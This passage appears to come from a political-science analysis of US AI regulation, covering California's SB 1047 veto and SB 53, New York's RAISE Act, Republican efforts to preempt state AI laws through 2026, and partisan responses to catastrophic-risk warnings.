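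The comparison with climate change is limited because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, and informed people who deny this are rejecting a settled finding. AI experts have no comparable agreement on the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so an informed Democrat and an informed Republican could disagree about it without either rejecting the science. For the same reason, legislators on either side of an AI bill can find well-qualified witnesses to support them.

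## California's frontier AI bill of 2024 and its successors

Eminent AI scientists disagreed over California's Senate Bill 1047, the first major American bill based on claims of catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature, which passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it that September, so the dispute did not simply follow party lines.

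### Models, harms and duties

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also become responsible for a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, or training it further on additional data. The thresholds for fine-tuning were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

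As chips became cheaper, the second test would have raised the amount of computation needed for a model to be covered, without any vote. If 10^18 operations cost $1, then 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the two tests coincide. If the price halves, the same training run costs $50 million, and the law would cover only models trained with more than twice as much computation. A state agency could have reset the computation figure from 2027, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. Wiener relied on the dollar figures to reassure small companies. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he stressed they would exempt most smaller start-ups.

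The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It also did not list racial bias, which had divided legislators over Colorado's insurance law, as a critical harm.

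The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and could not have punished employees who reported dangers.

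The bill also required cloud companies to identify any customer who rented enough computation to train a covered model. This rule applied to clusters of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

The bill let the attorney general sue over a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, but left injured people to rely on other laws. This was narrower than Michigan Public (2024) suggested when it summarised the bill as making technology companies legally liable for harms caused by their models. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $150 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45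 million, plus damages. In judging reasonable care, a court could compare a developer's safety plan with those of rivals with similar models, so one cautious company could have raised the standard for the rest.

### The dispute over open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download such an open model, run it privately and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The bill's shutdown duty did not cover these private copies, because the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and stopping the copies that the developer controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also describes the duty as applying to models that firms directly control. The duty, which reporters often called a "kill switch", still alarmed people who build on open models, because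 no company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

The duties before release were a more serious problem. A developer had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model, including unmodified copies and copies modified by others, would not cause critical harm. Someone who fine-tuned the model took over as the developer only if they passed the thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. This duty was much harsher on companies that publish their weights. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but one that has published them can do none of this, so it would have needed to be confident before release about what strangers could do with them.

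Supporters thought the burden belonged with the original developer, because it is best able to test a model and nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous one. Opponents thought this would concentrate AI in the few companies able to sell access to private models. Academics use open weights to study how models work, and start-ups use them to avoid depending on a large supplier. If Meta, the largest American publisher of open models, stopped releasing them, a start-up could lose the main models it builds on even if it had no duties under the bill. Wiener's exemption did not address that risk, so self-interest explains start-ups' opposition fairly easily.

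The bill did propose a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for start-ups and researchers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the plan already included a public cluster in March. But the final text only set up a group to design it, and only if the legislature provided the money.

### Large laboratories, scientists and actors

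Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI developer, supported it. After Wiener accepted amendments in August, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, although West Hawaii Today quotes it as saying that some aspects were still "concerning or ambiguous to us". OpenAI and Anthropic both sold access to private models and could both expect to exceed the thresholds, so their legal duties would have been nearly the same. Compliance costs therefore cannot explain much of the difference between their positions.

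The costs may not have been large in any case. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener says the bill merely put into law commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. If he was right, the companies objected less to writing safety plans than to letting a state enforce them. OpenAI said it objected because such rules belonged to the federal government, a position any company facing fifty state legislatures has good reason to take.

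Scientists were also divided over the bill. Wiener's office publicised the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom it called the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) calls Li the "godmother of AI" and reports that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. World Labs would have had to spend more than 40% of that money on a single training run before the bill covered it, so the direct cost to her company is a weak explanation for her position. She argued in Fortune that the bill would harm American innovation.

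SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and many well-known actors supported the bill, although a law about weapons and cyberattacks gave actors little. Their most obvious stake in AI is the copying of their faces and voices, and GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* notes that Newsom signed two other bills on that issue. Actors had struck in 2023 partly over AI, and lingering distrust of the companies probably contributed to their support for the bill.

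That distrust also featured in the campaign for the bill. Teri Olle, director of one of the bill's sponsors, called for holding "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power". Another sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, stressed testing and the harms that powerful models could cause. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations". Attacking large corporations was a way to turn a hard issue into an easy one. His office also claimed that technology workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill. The claim comes from the campaign, but if it is true, many employees disagreed with their employers about where their interests lay.

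Opposition from national Democrats in August 2024 left party leaders on both sides of the bill, which weakened any cue Democratic voters could take from its sponsorship. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". They argued that it focused too much on hypothetical disasters and too little on present harms, and that the science of testing models was immature. Some of them represented districts in or near Silicon Valley, so concern for local employers would also have been a reason to oppose it.

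### How the parties voted

At first, most Republicans who dealt with the bill did not vote on it. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* shows that a Senate committee approved it in May, with five Democrats in favour and two Republicans not voting. In June, all eight Democrats on the Assembly's privacy committee voted for it and the three Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan.

The full Assembly voted on 28 August. Wiener's office announced a "bipartisan" result of 49–15, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), has 48–16. The journal lists names without parties. Matching the names to parties, and adding the 15 members whom FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* counts as not voting, gives this breakdown:

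| | For | Against | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

Party predicted the vote fairly well. Among members who voted, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were in favour, a gap of 69 points. The phi coefficient, whose maximum is 1, comes to:

phi = (46 × 9 − 7 × 2) / √(53 × 11 × 48 × 16) = 400 / 669 ≈ 0.60

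Support for the bill was bipartisan only in the sense that two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. The split among Democrats is more striking, as 16 of the 62 did not vote for the bill. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a California bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly however many members take part.

On the same day, the Assembly voted on Assembly Bill 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated content about elections. The journal records 59 votes for it, all from Democrats, and eight against, all from Republicans. All seven Democrats who opposed SB 1047 voted for the election bill, so they did not oppose AI regulation in general. The election bill concerned political speech, on which the parties already had positions. It also applied to social media and other platforms, whereas SB 1047 applied to AI developers,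 which many Californian politicians regarded as the state's next great industry.

Opposition grew during the summer. The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32–1, with seven members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. On 29 August it approved the bill as amended by the Assembly by 30–9, according to FastDemocracy. Open States' record of another vote lists 31 Democrats and nine Republicans in the Senate. A strict party split with one Democrat absent would therefore produce the August result, but the totals alone don't prove that this happened.

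Opposition in the Assembly grew between the committee vote in June and the final vote in August, even though the bill had become milder. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, voted for it in committee but against it in August. The three Republicans who had missed the committee vote, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, voted no. The bill went through ten amended versions, and in August Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory division and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". If legislators had been weighing only the burden on companies, opposition should have fallen. Lobbying by companies and the statements from Washington both intensified as the final votes approached, and either could explain the shift. Some members may also have seen no reason to take a position until their vote counted.

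### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that only the federal government should deal with such dangers. He objected to regulating models by their cost and the amount of computation needed to develop them. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

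These complaints have different remedies: the law should cover more small models if they are dangerous, and interfere less with large models if many of their uses are harmless. A law based on use could do both, for example by regulating a small model used to design proteins but not a large one used to draft emails. But a developer often cannot know in advance how people will use a general-purpose model, and people planning an attack will not register their use as high-risk. For this reason, SB 1047 regulated the developer.

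Newsom's point about basic functions also overstated the bill's reach. The bill's duties concerned critical harms and applied to whoever trained the model, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under it. His point about small models was stronger. Training cost is only a rough measure of danger, and the bill gave the agency no power to lower the $100 million threshold if a cheaper model proved dangerous.

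The message also suggests other motives. It opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gives a governor reason to avoid offending them whatever he thinks of thresholds. Much of the rest concerns whose judgement should guide regulation. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", praised work "led by experts", and asked a group of academics that included Li to advise on future rules. Since Hinton and Bengio had endorsed the bill, he was choosing between experts more than defending expertise. His choice publicly recognised one set of scientists over another, which is the evidence one would look for to support the status account. But both sides honoured distinguished computer scientists, so the choice did not set one way of life against another as Prohibition had.

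### SB 53 and the same developer under two laws

In a 2025 report, Newsom's advisers recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on similar ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, or ban the release of a risky model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which had given only qualified support to the first bill, endorsed SB 53.

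SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, but drops the training-cost test and adds a revenue test. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

Suppose a well-funded start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at $0.60 per 10^18 operations, so the training costs $120 million. The company's revenue in the previous year was $200 million.

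| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| $120 million training cost | Above $100 million | Not relevant |
| $200 million annual revenue | Not relevant | Below $500 million |
| Result | All duties, including audits and the ban on risky releases | Basic disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection |

Under SB 1047, a first violation that harmed someone could have cost this company $12 million, and a later one $36 million. If the price of computation fell to $0.40, the same training run would cost $80 million, and SB 1047 would not apply, but SB 53 still would. If the company's revenue also rose to $600 million, it would have to publish a full safety plan from the following year, even though the model had not changed.

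SB 53's revenue test suits start-ups, since investors can give a company hundreds of millions of dollars for computation long before it earns that much from customers. But revenue is a worse measure of danger than the one Newsom rejected, because low sales do not make a company's model any safer. If his main objection had been to regulating by size, he should have vetoed SB 53 too, so the vetoed bill's restrictions and penalties probably mattered most to him. In his defence, a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers disclosure than when it can stop a release, and disclosure supplies some of the evidence he had asked for.

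New York went through a similar process with the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, a Democratic assembly member who also ran for Congress. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training, and it forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to SB 53, with a revenue threshold of $500 million and no ban on release. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois legislators took up the subject in 2026 with SB 315, when federal officials were already trying to override such state laws.

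The stronger version of the New York bill had passed the state Senate by 58–1. The chamber had 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for a ban on risky releases much like the one that nine Republicans in the California Assembly had opposed a year earlier. Republicans therefore did not automatically oppose such restrictions, although those in New York were in the minority and risked little by voting for a bill they could not block, and fewer AI developers are based there than in California. In both states the decisive resistance came from a Democratic governor, who was accountable for the state's economy and heard from the companies after the legislature had passed the bill.

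## The fight over blocking state AI laws

By the time Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, Republicans in Washington had tried twice to stop states from making such laws. Both attempts failed, although Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Preemption had looked like a hard issue, but its opponents on the right, who were arguing mostly with other Republicans, turned it into an easy one within weeks by calling it a favour to "Big Tech".

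### A ban tied to broadband money

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium had no conditions attached (Axios, 2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that aren't about the budget from such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money.

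His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states grants to build internet networks. States that regulated AI would get none of the new money. *The AI moratorium*, a commentary by lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, identified a much larger penalty. After a revision that the Senate's parliamentarian seems to have requested, a state that declined the new money could regulate AI as it liked. But a state that took any of it and then enforced AI rules could lose all its BEAD funding, including its share of the $42.45 billion already committed but not yet spent.

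A state entitled to 2% of each pot would gain $10 million by accepting the new money, but would put $849 million at risk if it later regulated AI. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the committee said the condition did not apply to the whole $42 billion. LawAI interpreted the text as still allowing the condition to apply to the full amount, and campaigners used that interpretation to alarm the states.

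LawAI also noted that rich states that want to regulate AI, such as California and New York, could afford to refuse the money, while poorer and more rural states might take it and stop regulating. This weakened an argument that Republican supporters had made for the moratorium. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI start-up, had welcomed it because it "stops blue states like California and New York" from helping China, but under Cruz's redraft those states could avoid it most easily.

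On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but wrote that "we cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". The laws they cited were modest. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was talking to an AI system.

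### Why the compromise collapsed

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had long campaigned for online protections for children. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and let states keep general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

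The exemption covered such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase the draft left to the courts to interpret. A law against cloning singers' voices is meant to burden voice-cloning software, so a company could argue that the law failed this test. The Institute for Law and AI expected more litigation and thought the wording would not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, blamed technology lobbyists for a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

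Blackburn withdrew on Monday night, saying that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against it.

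That result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Even Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that four of them had openly opposed the moratorium from the beginning. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, those four made a majority of 51. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, the count would have been 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice-president supports it. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support. On these numbers it would have been close, and some Republicans may have had unstated doubts. Once she changed sides, the others had no reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose.

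### One market or fifty legislatures

The best argument for preemption is that a duty one large state imposes before a model's release is in practice a duty everywhere, because developers train a model once and sell it throughout the country. Voters in Arkansas use models regulated by California's legislature, over which they have no say. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that conflicting rules cost small firms most. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it.

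*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate largely assumes the economic benefit it is meant to show. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Supporters of preemption often cite the thousand or so bills as evidence of a patchwork of state laws, but only about one in nine became law.

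Supporters also said state rules would help China. Cruz's committee warned in its talking points of states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted companies to build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, also publicly supported the moratorium. The argument has some force against state laws that could delay the release of a frontier model, but little against the laws the governors listed, since a ban on fake sexual images of children would not slow the training of a model. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, said all conservatives wanted to beat China and differed only over how.

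Opponents answered the demand for national rules by pointing out that none existed, so the moratorium would have removed state laws and put nothing in their place. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to legislate on privacy or deepfakes while the states had acted. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products without accountability. TechNet, another trade group, said a pause would support Congress in writing a proper framework. A pause might equally have removed the pressure to write one, because an industry already protected from state laws has less reason to accept federal rules.

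The length of the ban troubled people who had no general objection to preemption. Greene wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and that restricting the states was potentially dangerous. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted her state to keep its light regulation, but she had just helped pass a law protecting children, and the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes her as saying that companies should not "beta-test on our kids". It also lists unemployment among the worries of Trump's populist supporters, though child safety was much more prominent in the campaign against the moratorium.

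### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. House leaders acted at Trump's request, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025). In a post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and accused some states of trying to put diversity ideology into AI models.

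Republican governors objected again, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, who had both signed the June letter, and Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had not, according to Raga Justin of Bloomberg Government. Democrats in Congress sent their leaders a letter of "strong opposition", which the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, as Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and one of the moratorium's earliest opponents, responded in a post quoted by Quartz: "This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT."

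Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December. The order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the partisan claim that he had ended his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also used broadband money to put pressure on states, as Cruz had tried to do, by making those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for their share of the funds left for purposes other than building networks.

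An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and Congress has passed hardly any laws on AI. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission offered a basis for claiming such a conflict. In a proposed policy statement, it argued that federal regulation already overrides laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024 wherever the two clash. Butler's group replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

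Colorado had already changed the law by then. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. On 14 May, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Butler's group as saying that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can influence a legislature, because the state has to weigh the cost and uncertainty of defending its law. But the replacement might have passed without the lawsuits, since Democratic governors in California and New York had weakened AI bills without facing a federal lawsuit.

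### From a ceiling to a floor

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described as the latest of several on Capitol Hill. Unlike the moratorium, it would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

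In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill therefore limits preemption to rules on developers, where the argument for a single market is strongest because a company trains one model for everyone.

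On 19 November, after Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027, Trahan published a plan to turn the bill's ceiling into a floor. A ceiling blocks state rules in an area even if they are stricter than the federal one, while a floor blocks only weaker rules. If federal law required developers to report serious incidents within seven days, a ceiling would override both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's usual 15 days, but a floor would override only California's. Deadlines are easy to compare, but a court would struggle to apply a floor to a state law that demanded faster reports and no audits, because that law would be stricter than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another.

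| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Ten-year ban, later a condition on broadband money | Removed, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Provision in the defence bill | State AI rules blocked | Left out by congressional leaders |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force, with no court ruling on its theory |
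| March 2026 | White House framework | A single, light national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Same sponsors introduced a new bill in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in three areas | Trahan is rewriting it |
| November 2026 | Trahan's rewrite | Only weaker state laws blocked | Obernolte has not signed on |

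A floor would give the industry much less than it asked for, because the strictest state could still set the standard for a model sold nationally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. It counts at least 56 Democrats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A bill with a floor would therefore need votes from some Republican senators, and the obvious candidates are those who fought the moratorium. At the start of December, no federal statute blocked state AI laws.

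Democrats moved from a freeze on state AI laws to a federal floor more because of the election than because of any change in principle. In June, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get any bill through a Republican House, but by November she no longer did. Most Democrats opposed broad preemption throughout, though some were willing to accept a limited form in exchange for audits and incident reports.

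### Harm, authority or resentment

Industry interest explains fairly well who asked for preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The trade groups that complained most about its defeat represent such companies, and some of the same firms and investors later paid for super PACs that campaign for a national framework. But Anthropic opposed the moratorium, even though the moratorium would have spared it the same state laws as its rivals. Companies with similar legal costs had also split over California's 2024 bill.

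Some opponents also had material interests that did not depend on their view of technology executives. Blackburn represented Tennessee, where Nashville's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act. Governors and state legislators stood to lose some of their power, which helps explain why Paxton and Cruz disagreed although both are Republicans from Texas.

Resentment of big tech companies is nevertheless easy to find. Davis told viewers of Bannon's programme to reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Bannon said, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade." The grievance is older than the AI debate. Many conservatives believe that social media companies suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R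 Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, said "the animus surrounding Big Tech" made the difference. He had a reason to blame animus for the defeat of his own idea, but Sanders came close to agreeing when she wrote after the vote, "This is how you take on big tech!" (quoted by The Markup, 2025).

Sanders had also led the 17 governors, whose letter never mentions Big Tech. In it, they call AI a critical sector and base their case on state powers and particular laws. Politicians gave legal and practical reasons when writing to congressional leaders, and at least one of them described a contest with a powerful elite when addressing the public. One would expect this if governors used resentment mainly to win support for a position they already had other reasons to hold. Resentment may have been closer to the motive itself for Bannon and Davis, who had no state powers to defend.

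Blackburn's "kids, creators, and conservatives" covers three different complaints. Children face physical and psychological harm, creators may lose income, and the complaint about conservatives is mostly about respect and who decides what people may say online. Cruz's compromise offered concessions on the first two but not the third. This came close to testing whether opponents were defending interests or status, since concessions of this kind should win them over only if interests were what mattered. The compromise failed, but its conditions were so doubtful that someone who cared only about children could sensibly have refused it, so the failure is weak evidence for the status account.

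The later FRONTIER Act protects state laws on minors much more plainly than earlier proposals did, but Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, still objects to a three-year limit on the states because, he says, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection suggests a third position, in which the state's authority to respond matters more than either a particular harm or dislike of the companies.

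Religious opponents fit neither account well. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, called building an intelligence greater than the human mind "blasphemous". Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaigner who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the central issue for the right was "man's place in the cosmos". This looks more like moral conviction than a defence of believers' standing against engineers, because people who hold that God gave humans a special place would object to a machine that took it, whoever built the machine.

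Supporters of preemption also appealed to group loyalties. Cruz blamed his defeat on China, Governor Newsom and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to impose "woke AI", and did not mention the Republican governors. He presented a dispute among Republicans as one between the parties, but failed to persuade Republicans whose own states had passed AI laws.

### Whether Trump's word was enough

The July 2025 vote is a poor test of whether Republicans follow Trump on AI, because he gave senators little indication of what he wanted, and they could vote with the majority without defying him. Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Cruz told colleagues that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but after the vote the White House announced that Trump fully supported the bill without it.

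By late November, Trump had clearly signalled his support for the provision blocking state AI laws. House leaders followed him, while Hawley, Greene and at least three governors publicly resisted. Since the provision never came to a vote, nobody knows how many Republicans would have opposed it. The defence bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, which most Democrats could have withheld. Trump's support was therefore not enough to get the provision passed, but its failure doesn't show that most Republican legislators rejected it.

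Utah provides a more direct test. In early 2026 Fiefia introduced a bill modelled closely on California's law, with the same thresholds, and added child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. This sequence is consistent with Republicans taking their cue from the White House, especially since those on the committee had not opposed the bill. However, most state AI bills fail without White House intervention, so this one might have failed anyway, and Fiefia says that he withdrew it and will reintroduce it.

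In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nothing indicates that AI decided the race, and many voters may never have heard of the letter. The result shows only that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still easily win a primary, which legislators in other states are likely to notice.

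Conservative activists also held their position. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, went beyond defending state laws and asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contrasted this with the prevailing view inside the White House, which favoured light regulation and the removal of most state AI laws. That week Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had thought was settled, and Fortune (2026) credited technology billionaires with changing his mind. The billionaires evidently had more influence on Trump than the activists did, but his decision did not change the activists' position.

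Ordinary Republicans get conflicting cues from their party's politicians. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians to learn what to think, and that Trump presents technology executives as the good guys while Blackburn and Greene warn against them. Zaller's model predicts little sorting when cues conflict, which fits the uncertainty Annenberg found about whether Washington or the states should lead on AI. Republican opinion on preemption could still move quickly if the party's leaders agreed, particularly now that the main alternative to Trump's plan is a Democratic bill.

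## Catastrophic-risk warnings in party politics, 2025 and 2026

Steve Bannon, who fought the ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, went much further that October, when he and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Over the following year, the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, a company known for warning about AI catastrophe, and Trump rejected the slowdown that its chief executive wanted. Either dispute could have led Republicans to associate such warnings with Democrats, but by late 2026 neither party had a unified position on the danger itself.

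### A prohibition that left and right could sign

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley ignored the group's March 2023 request for a six-month halt to AI training.

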